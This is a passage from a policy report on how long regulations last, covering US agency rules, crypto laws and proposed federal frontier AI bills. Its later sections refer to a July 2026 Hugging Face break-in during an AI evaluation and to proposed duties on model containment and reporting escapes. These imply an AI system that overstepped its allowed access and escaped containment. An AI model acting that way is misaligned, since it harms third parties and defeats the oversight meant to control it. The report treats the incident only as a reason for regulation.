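Treaties are hard to place in the ranking. A government that leaves a treaty cannot end it for the other members, and the Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice. But US presidents have withdrawn the country from treaties without asking Congress, as Trump did in 2019 with a nuclear missile treaty that the Senate had approved in 1988. A treaty can therefore be easier for a single country to leave than a statute is to repeal. Legislators can guard against this by writing the treaty's duties into national law, as Congress did for the Montreal Protocol in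 1990.

### How Congress can cancel an agency rule

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 created the fast route in the table, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) describes the procedure. An agency must send each new rule to Congress before the rule takes effect. Members then have 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, not counting periods when either chamber is away for more than three days. Each resolution can reject only one rule and must reject all of it.

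After 20 days, 30 senators can sign a petition to take the resolution out of committee. A simple majority can then bring it to the floor, where debate lasts at most ten hours and nobody can propose amendments. Another simple majority passes it. The House has no such fast track, so its majority party decides whether to hold a vote. If both chambers pass the resolution, the president can sign or veto it, as with any bill.

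If the resolution becomes law, the rule counts as never having had any effect. The agency also may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form, a phrase the act doesn't define, unless a later law allows that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress*, agencies had reissued two cancelled rules by January 2021, both on subjects where another statute required the agency to have a rule. The fast track works only against rules, not against an agency's orders in individual cases, as The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) explains.

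Presidents rarely approve the repeal of their own administration's rules, so the procedure matters most after an election. If an agency submits a rule near the end of a session of Congress, the next session gets a new period to reject it. The cut-off date depends on how many days Congress sits, and it fell in June in 2016 and in August in 2020 and 2024. An agency that wants to protect a rule from the next president should therefore finish it by about the spring of an election year.

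Whether these resolutions become law depends heavily on the president. Members of Congress introduced more than 200 of them in 2023 and 2024, a record according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. President Biden vetoed all 11 that reached him, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. In 2025, with Trump in office, 22 became law. That brought the total since 1996 to 42, of which Trump had signed 38 (Ballotpedia (2025)).

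### Accounting guidance that outlasted a vote in Congress

In March 2022, in an accounting bulletin known as SAB 121, the SEC's staff told companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers to record it on their own balance sheets, as a liability with a matching asset. Companies that hold shares for customers don't have to do this. The difference is expensive for a bank, which needs capital in proportion to its assets. If a bank had to hold capital worth 8% of its assets, looking after $1 billion of customers' Bitcoin would require an extra $80 million of capital, while looking after $1 billion of their shares would require no extra capital.

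The staff worried that customers would lose their money if a crypto company was hacked or went bankrupt, and several large ones went bankrupt that year. Because the bulletin was guidance, the staff issued it without asking for public comment. The SEC didn't send it to Congress either.

Guidance can still count as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. In October 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that SAB 121 was a rule under the act. Under Senate practice, members can publish such an opinion in the Congressional Record to start the 60-day period for overturning the guidance, however old it is. In 2018 Congress used this method to cancel a five-year-old bulletin on car loans. An agency that doesn't submit its guidance to Congress therefore leaves it open to cancellation for longer.

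In May 2024 the House voted 228 to 182 to cancel SAB 121, and the Senate agreed by 60 to 38. Biden vetoed the resolution. The House tried to override the veto in July but got only 228 of the 275 votes it needed. The SEC's staff withdrew the bulletin on 23 January 2025, three days after Trump took office, by publishing another bulletin.

The veto still matters in late 2026 because the resolution would have barred the SEC from issuing similar guidance again. Without that bar, a future SEC could restore SAB 121 as quickly as the current one dropped it.

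### A tax rule finished too late

On a decentralised exchange, people swap tokens through software without a company holding their money. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted the businesses that run these exchanges' websites to report customers' sales, as stockbrokers do. The businesses replied that they didn't know who their customers were.

The IRS took 16 months to turn its proposed rules for all crypto brokers into final ones. It published the proposal in August 2023, received more than 44,000 comments and split the work in two. It finished the rule for ordinary exchanges, which hold customers' tokens, in July 2024. It finished the rule for decentralised exchanges at the end of December, three weeks before Trump's inauguration. That rule would have applied from 2027.

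The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars, Final* lists resolutions from both chambers against the second rule. The Senate passed its own resolution in March 2025, then had to vote again on the House's version because revenue bills must start in the House. Trump signed the repeal on 10 April.

The two halves make an unusually good comparison because the same agency developed them from one proposal. Exchanges have had to report sales since 2025 under the July rule, which came before the August cut-off, but Congress repealed the December rule, which came after it. The industry also objected much more strongly to the December rule. The change of party does not fully explain the repeal either, since 76 Democrats voted for it when it passed the House by 292 to 132. The late date left the rule open to repeal, and organised opposition probably supplied the votes.

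A 2021 statute still defines crypto brokers broadly enough that the IRS thought it covered these businesses, but the repeal bars the IRS from writing substantially the same rule to apply it.

### Can consultation protect a rule from an election?

The repeal of US broadband privacy rules is a clearer test of what consultation can do when political control changes. In spring 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, proposed that internet providers get customers' permission before using or sharing most of their personal data. It received more than 275,000 submissions. Critics, including staff at another federal agency, thought permission should depend on how sensitive the data was. In response, the FCC changed the rules to require permission for sensitive data, such as browsing history and location, but let providers use other data unless customers objected.

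The FCC adopted the rules in October 2016 by three votes to two, with both Republicans opposed. Trump won the presidential election 12 days later. In March 2017 the Senate voted 50 to 48 to cancel the rules and the House agreed by 215 to 205, with no Democrats in favour. Trump signed the repeal on 3 April, before the main duties took effect.

Consultation evidently improved the FCC's rules, but it didn't win over the people who could remove them. Internet providers still objected that they would face stricter limits than Google and Facebook, and the incoming majority agreed. One case can't show that consultation never helps. It seems to have preserved part of a law in Colorado, but opponents there were bargaining with the legislators who would vote on the outcome, while the FCC's opponents only had to wait for an election.

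Finishing the privacy rules earlier would have changed how they could be undone. The FCC's net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, dated from early 2015 and so were too old to be repealed under the Congressional Review Act. The new FCC had to remove them through its own rule-making, which it voted to do in December 2017. A later FCC restored them in 2024, before an appeals court struck them down in January 2025. The FCC could not have restored the privacy rules in the same form.

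The ban on reissuing the 2016 rules may be narrower than it looks. Those rules included a duty to tell customers about data breaches, and the FCC adopted a separate breach rule in 2023. In August 2025 a divided appeals court upheld the 2023 rule, reasoning that one part of a cancelled package is not substantially the same as the whole. States also filled some of the gap. Maine passed a law in 2019 requiring internet providers to get customers' permission.

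### India's banking ban

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, gave banks three months to stop serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrency. It did this through a circular, a binding instruction that needs no vote in parliament. Exchanges could no longer take deposits in rupees, and some closed.

An industry association challenged the circular, and the Supreme Court struck it down in March 2020. The judges accepted that the central bank had the power to act, even before any harm occurred, but held that a measure this severe had to be proportionate to the danger. The central bank could not show that any bank it supervised had suffered from dealing with crypto exchanges, and it had not properly considered milder measures. Cryptocurrency itself was still legal in India.

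The central bank could issue a circular quickly, without first collecting evidence or comparing alternatives, which made the mistake easier. But the legal form did not directly cause the circular's defeat, since courts can apply a proportionality test to statutes too. An impact assessment would have covered what the judges found missing. The ruling came too late for the exchanges that had closed. India has since regulated the business by other means, taxing gains at 30% from 2022 and applying its money-laundering law to exchanges from 2023.

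### Crypto laws made by legislatures

The Commission proposed the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, and it became law in May 2023. The first duties applied from June 2024 and covered stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one euro. Lawmakers feared these could disrupt ordinary payments. Duties for exchanges and other services followed in December 2024, though firms already operating under national rules could have until 1 July 2026 to get a licence.

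MiCA took effect on schedule even though some of its technical standards were late, as the AI Act's were. One likely reason is that a licence from one EU country lets a firm operate in all 27, and a delay would have postponed that benefit along with the duties. MiCA also led large exchanges to stop offering Tether, the biggest stablecoin, to European customers because its issuer had no EU authorisation.

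Enforcement has been less even. In 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators complained that standards differed too much between countries and asked for EU-level supervision, which the Commission proposed that December. All of MiCA's start dates have now passed, so the remaining dispute is mainly about who should supervise the companies.

The United States passed its first major crypto statute, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. Companies that issue stablecoins must back each dollar of stablecoins with a dollar of cash or similarly safe assets, and publish their reserves each month. The act takes effect on 18 January 2027, 18 months after Trump signed it, or 120 days after regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. This is a readiness trigger with a fixed final date, like the one the Commission wanted for high-risk AI.

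The GENIUS Act took less than six months from its first draft, compared with 32 for MiCA. It lost its first procedural vote in the Senate, then passed there 68 to 30 after revisions. In the House, 102 Democrats voted for it. That support makes repeal unlikely even though Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. But the crypto industry also wanted this law, so its survival is little evidence of whether a statute the industry opposed would last.

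The next bill, the Clarity Act, has fared worse. It would divide supervision of the wider crypto market between the SEC and the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get the larger share. The House passed a version in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking it up, short of the 60 votes needed (CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*). All the Democrats who voted and four Republicans voted against. The bill was still pending on 22 October (EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*). It will lapse in early January unless the present Congress passes it.

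Without such a law, US crypto policy depends heavily on who controls the White House, as NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports. For example, the SEC sued the exchange Coinbase in 2023 and dropped the case in February 2025. Coinbase's vice chair told NPR that even people who hate crypto should want it regulated. Opponents answered that the bill would write far too lenient rules into law. If they are right, they have good reason to prefer unstable regulation for now, because a later SEC could tighten it without 60 Senate votes.

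### President Biden's order on AI

Biden's main AI policy was an executive order of October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of safety tests. The legal basis for these requirements was a 1950 law on defence production. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a formal agency rule for the reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

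The order had lasted less than 15 months, but parts of its work survived. The government's AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept testing models. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations reappeared in California's SB 53, which a president cannot revoke. An executive order can therefore serve as a useful trial run if legislators copy what works before the next president takes office.

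### The fight over state AI laws

Trump's supporters in Congress then tried to stop states from regulating AI. Only federal law can preempt a state law, so they needed a statute, and an ordinary bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. They instead put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill, which could pass with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars provisions from such a bill if they don't really concern the budget. To get around it, a Senate committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

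Opposition came from both parties, including 40 state attorneys general and hundreds of legislators by EPIC's count. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates how unpopular preemption was, because a compromise had just collapsed and, once the moratorium was certain to lose, even Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it.

Its supporters soon tried again. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language that November. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws in court and calls for a national framework from Congress that would preempt them, but it cannot cancel them itself. The Justice Department set up a task force for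 the lawsuits on 9 January 2026, and its first visible step was to join xAI's case against Colorado.

In *Colorado's AI Reset*, Priebe and Riley (2026) say they think pressure from Washington sped up the final rewrite of Colorado's AI law. A federal order that cannot change state law can thus still influence legislators who expect an expensive lawsuit. The authors also advise companies not to count on preemption, since state AI laws remain in effect unless Congress or a court acts.

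Proposals for preemption have become narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years instead of ten, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its "sweeping preemption".

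Seven weeks later the two introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would require large developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the weeks of feedback helped narrow the bill's preemption of state laws. By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)).

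Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act again. It is one of the three main frontier AI proposals before Congress, and none of them would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They call this "a remarkable shift". Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, so the narrower preemption may have lost the bill some Republican support.

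All three proposals will need to start again in the new Congress in January, when Democrats take over both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Trump can veto one until January 2029, and senators in the minority can filibuster it. A federal standard will therefore probably need support from both parties, and it may have to include some preemption of state laws to get that support. If so, the length and scope of the preemption matter a lot. A three-year limit works like a sunset clause, so states could enforce their own laws again unless Congress renewed the preemption. A permanent ban on stricter state laws would repeat the problem of the CAN-SPAM Act.

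### Speed against ease of reversal

Among the rules that were later undone, those that took longest to prepare lasted the shortest time. We would expect the opposite if slower adoption made rules safer.

| Rule | Time from public proposal to adoption | Time from adoption until undone |
|---|---|---|
| SAB 121 | No proposal | 34 months |
| India's banking circular | No proposal | 23 months |
| Biden's AI order | No proposal | 15 months |
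| Broadband privacy rules | 7 months | 5 months |
| Tax rule for decentralised exchanges | 16 months | 3 months |

These cases don't show that consultation harms rules. The two rules that went through consultation came at the end of a presidency because consulting took up the preceding months, while SAB 121 came early in a presidency. It is also impossible to estimate a failure rate from five cases that all ended badly. But the cases suggest that an agency should plan its schedule back from the next election before it chooses a legal form.

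To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an agency starts work six months into a president's four-year term, and the next president wants to undo the result. Guidance issued immediately would last 42 months, until the new president's staff withdrew it. A rule that took 18 months to write would be in force for the last 24 months of the term, and if the new administration then needed 18 months to repeal it properly, it would also last 42 months. But if the rule took 40 months to write, the agency would issue it two months before the term ended, and Congress could cancel it a few months later.

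The legal form should also depend on what the rule requires companies to do. Guidance or an order is enough to collect information or test an idea, since little is lost if it is withdrawn. A duty to build expensive safeguards needs a statute, because a company that expects the next president to cancel the duty will put off the spending. The statute can leave technical details to an agency, which can then change them without reopening debate over the duty.

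Audits of frontier AI developers are a current example. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given these companies until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois's audit law will apply a year later. But a later White House could drop the federal demand without a vote, whereas the Illinois requirement will remain unless the state legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or Congress preempts it. Congress could make the federal requirement last by putting it into a statute while the auditors are at work.

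## Checking a proposed AI law before the vote

Legislators could have spotted many of the weaknesses in these laws before voting on them, such as the EU's reliance on unwritten standards or the lack of committed support for Colorado's first law. The seven questions below test for weaknesses like these. An adviser can answer most of them from the draft, its amendment history and letters from interest groups.

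| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can those bound comply on the start date? | The tools exist, or an official must supply a substitute by an earlier date | The duties need a document that its authors can finish whenever they like |
| Who bears the visible cost? | A few firms that can fix the problem once | Millions of people who must act every time |
| Who was consulted before the text was fixed? | Drafts changed after criticism from groups that could block or defend the law | Main duties appeared in the last week, or sponsors promise to repair the law after signing it |
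| Who can undo the law, and how? | The central duties are in a statute | The central duties are in guidance, an order or a rule due just before an election |
| What makes it stricter or looser later? | A scheduled step that applies unless legislators vote to stop it | A review with no date, or an official who can loosen the rule without giving reasons |
| Who will defend it? | Groups with money, jobs or a reputation at stake | Its natural supporters call it weak |
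| Would it still protect anyone if it survived? | A real past incident would have triggered a duty | Companies could comply without changing anything |

To answer the first question, the adviser can list every document a company will need on the start date, who must produce it and by when. Any line without a name or a date is a likely cause of delay. To answer the last question, the adviser can test the draft against a real incident. For frontier models, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good choice. The adviser can check whether the draft would have required OpenAI to report it and whether it would have given anyone the power to stop the evaluation.

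Adding up the good and bad signs would be a mistake because some matter more than others. A law that protects nobody isn't worth saving, however well it does on the other six questions, but drafters can quickly fix a bad start date. Some answers also change how much others matter. If one official can undo a rule, it needs much stronger defenders than a rule that only Congress can remove.

The test comes from a few cases, most of them famous because something went wrong, and nobody has validated it on other laws. It gives no probability that a law will last. For the cases in earlier sections, it would have wrongly predicted a delay for the EU's crypto regulation, which started on time, and a longer life for the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits than they had. A fair trial would have people apply the test to drafts of randomly chosen old laws, without knowing what happened next, and compare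 their answers with the results.

### Three proposals in Congress

Three US federal proposals on frontier AI were under discussion in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer followed with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff with the MONITOR Act. The table relies mainly on Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three.

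| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Undergo evaluation; no binding federal safety standards | Undergo evaluation and get approval before release | Meet government-set safety standards, keep a safety framework and report incidents; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
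| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Start dates | July version: rules due within 180 days of passage | Hashim and colleagues give none | Emergency halting orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
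| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The three proposals share some answers to the test. Each puts the work on the companies that build the most advanced models, so none repeats the cookie rule's mistake of relying on users. Each would be a statute, which a later president cannot revoke alone.

But each law also places its regulator in a department whose head the president can dismiss. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A president who disliked one of these laws could slow its enforcement without asking Congress to amend it.

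State laws offer some protection if the federal regulator does nothing. Illinois, for example, could still require its audits. But the sponsors may have to bargain over this protection to win Republican votes. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the first version of the FRONTIER Act, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before Trahan agreed, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three current proposals, instead wants to leave room "for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

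If preemption has to come back, Congress could let each federal duty replace the matching state duty only once the federal duty is in force. Companies would have to follow state rules for longer, but a federal delay would not create a period when neither duty applies.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has a good public record of consultation. Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft in June to collect feedback (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trahan later said that criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer group, was "a big reason" the July bill was so strong (Capitol Releases). Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, had doubts about the June draft but praised the July bill's narrower preemption and its auditing rules.

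In July, Obernolte and fellow Republican Scott Franklin defended the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules while regulating only "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version no longer helps avoid that patchwork, and Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte about the bill.

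If the act passes, the most likely problem is delay. The July version relied on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and receive companies' reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill established this office in a single line of its definitions section, yet required all the rules within 180 days. The White House badly missed a shorter deadline for its pathogen policy, even though it didn't have to set up a new office first. If the revised act keeps the July schedule, developers could easily reach the start date without rules to follow, and they would have a good argument for more time.

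Congress could reduce that risk by letting developers meet the federal duties with the safety plans and incident reports they already prepare under California's SB 53, until the federal rules are ready. Disclosure would then start on time, but protection would be weaker at first because of the gaps in SB 53, and federal audits would have to wait for the rules.

The act does worst on the last question. Without binding standards, auditors may have little to check a developer against except the developer's own safety framework. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies sent Senate leaders its minimum demands. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks for mandatory standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and the preservation of state laws. The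 revised FRONTIER Act meets the third demand but not the first. Public Knowledge signed the letter and also supports the July bill, so a group may back a law that falls short of its stated minimum. Such supporters may not fight hard to keep the law, though.

Critics also objected to how the July version treated whistleblowers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the bill gave them no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* says instead that any member of the public could use the bill's channel for reporting incidents, but that employees who did so would risk their jobs. It suggests restoring the whistleblower protections in the June draft. Such protections matter more in a disclosure law than in most others, since employees may be the only people who know that a company's report is wrong.

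Developers may not defend the act. Anthropic has supported state laws, but in October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood and warns that it could prevent stronger regulation. A compromise between the two texts might survive for years because it would require so little.

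### The MONITOR Act

Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He also praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies. His MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, goes further by requiring approval before a company can release an advanced model.

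Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could help the bill, because companies currently can't see all the rules they are subject to. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework and it was unclear which models it covered. A statute could set out the criteria and give a rejected company a basis for appeal.

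An approval system makes the cost of regulation easy to see. If a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day, each 30-day month spent waiting for approval costs the developer $300 million, and its customers can see that the product is late. If the wait prevents an attack, nobody can identify the people it saved. The developer therefore has both the money and the public argument to demand faster decisions.

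The law would most likely be weakened. If applications pile up, companies will probably ask Congress for automatic approval after a set number of days, or for exemptions for updates to existing models. Either could turn approval into a formality. The regulator might also approve models too readily to avoid complaints. A company could also challenge a refusal in court, as xAI challenged Colorado's much lighter requirements.

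Congress could limit the approval requirement to models that independent testers find capable of specified harms, such as breaking into well-defended networks. Other models would need only a notice and the test results. This rule, called a capability trigger, would keep the number of applications small enough for officials to examine each one properly. However, a dangerous model that the testers misjudged would reach the public without approval. Officials could reduce this risk by repeating some of the tests themselves.

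Another weakness is that a rule about release does not cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's own evaluation. MONITOR would need separate duties on testing and containment to address such incidents, and adding them would improve safety more than making the approval process stricter.

### The SAFE AI Act

Rep. Sara Jacobs argues for the SAFE AI Act by saying that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and asked for comments, then released the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Thirteen days leaves little time for consultation, but the text is a discussion draft, so critics can still change it.

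This proposal would probably protect people best if it survived. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, so officials could find problems before release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company like Hugging Face could presumably seek compensation. If victims could sue directly, this part of the law could still work when the regulator did nothing, and trial lawyers would have a reason to defend the law. But liability divided Colorado's negotiators for months, and it will create opposition to this proposal too.

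The draft's most contested power may be its control over the pace of AI development. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. They consider this power the most important part of the proposal, and it is also the part that most directly threatens developers' plans.

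Hashim and colleagues' main criticism is that most measures would not apply for 18 months, which they call "a very, very long wait". There is a reasonable case for the delay, since officials need time to write the standards and companies need time to read them, and the EU had problems because it left too little time. But the delay would also extend into the next presidential election.

Suppose Trump signed the act on 1 March 2027, which would be very fast. Most measures would begin 18 months later, on 1 September 2028, about two months before the presidential election. If he signed it after 20 July 2027, they would begin under the next president. Standards that officials finished in the summer of 2028 might miss the Congressional Review Act cut-off. The new Congress could then cancel them, leaving the act in force without them.

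The main danger is therefore that a new administration delays or weakens the standards before companies have invested much in meeting them. A president who favours strict rules would remove the danger, but the sponsors can't count on having one.

They could write a few temporary duties into the statute itself, starting 90 days after signing and lasting until the full standards apply. Two good candidates are containing models during tests and promptly reporting any escape. Congress could not cancel these duties through the fast procedure for agency rules, and companies would have to start building secure test systems well before the election. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

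This change would slow the bill's passage somewhat, because legislators would have to agree on the wording of the temporary duties first. The officials writing the permanent standards would also have to enforce the temporary duties, which might delay the standards. The temporary duties would not replace the permanent standards, which could cover many more dangers.

The emergency power also needs attention because it starts almost at once. In the first 18 months, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model before the department had written the standards that define acceptable risk. Jacobs describes the power as "targeted" and meant for serious and immediate danger, and the sponsors promise due process. The final text should specify what evidence the secretary needs, how long an order lasts and how quickly a court can review it. Otherwise, a developer could challenge an order that blocks a major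 release for lack of evidence, as India's crypto industry did with the banking ban.
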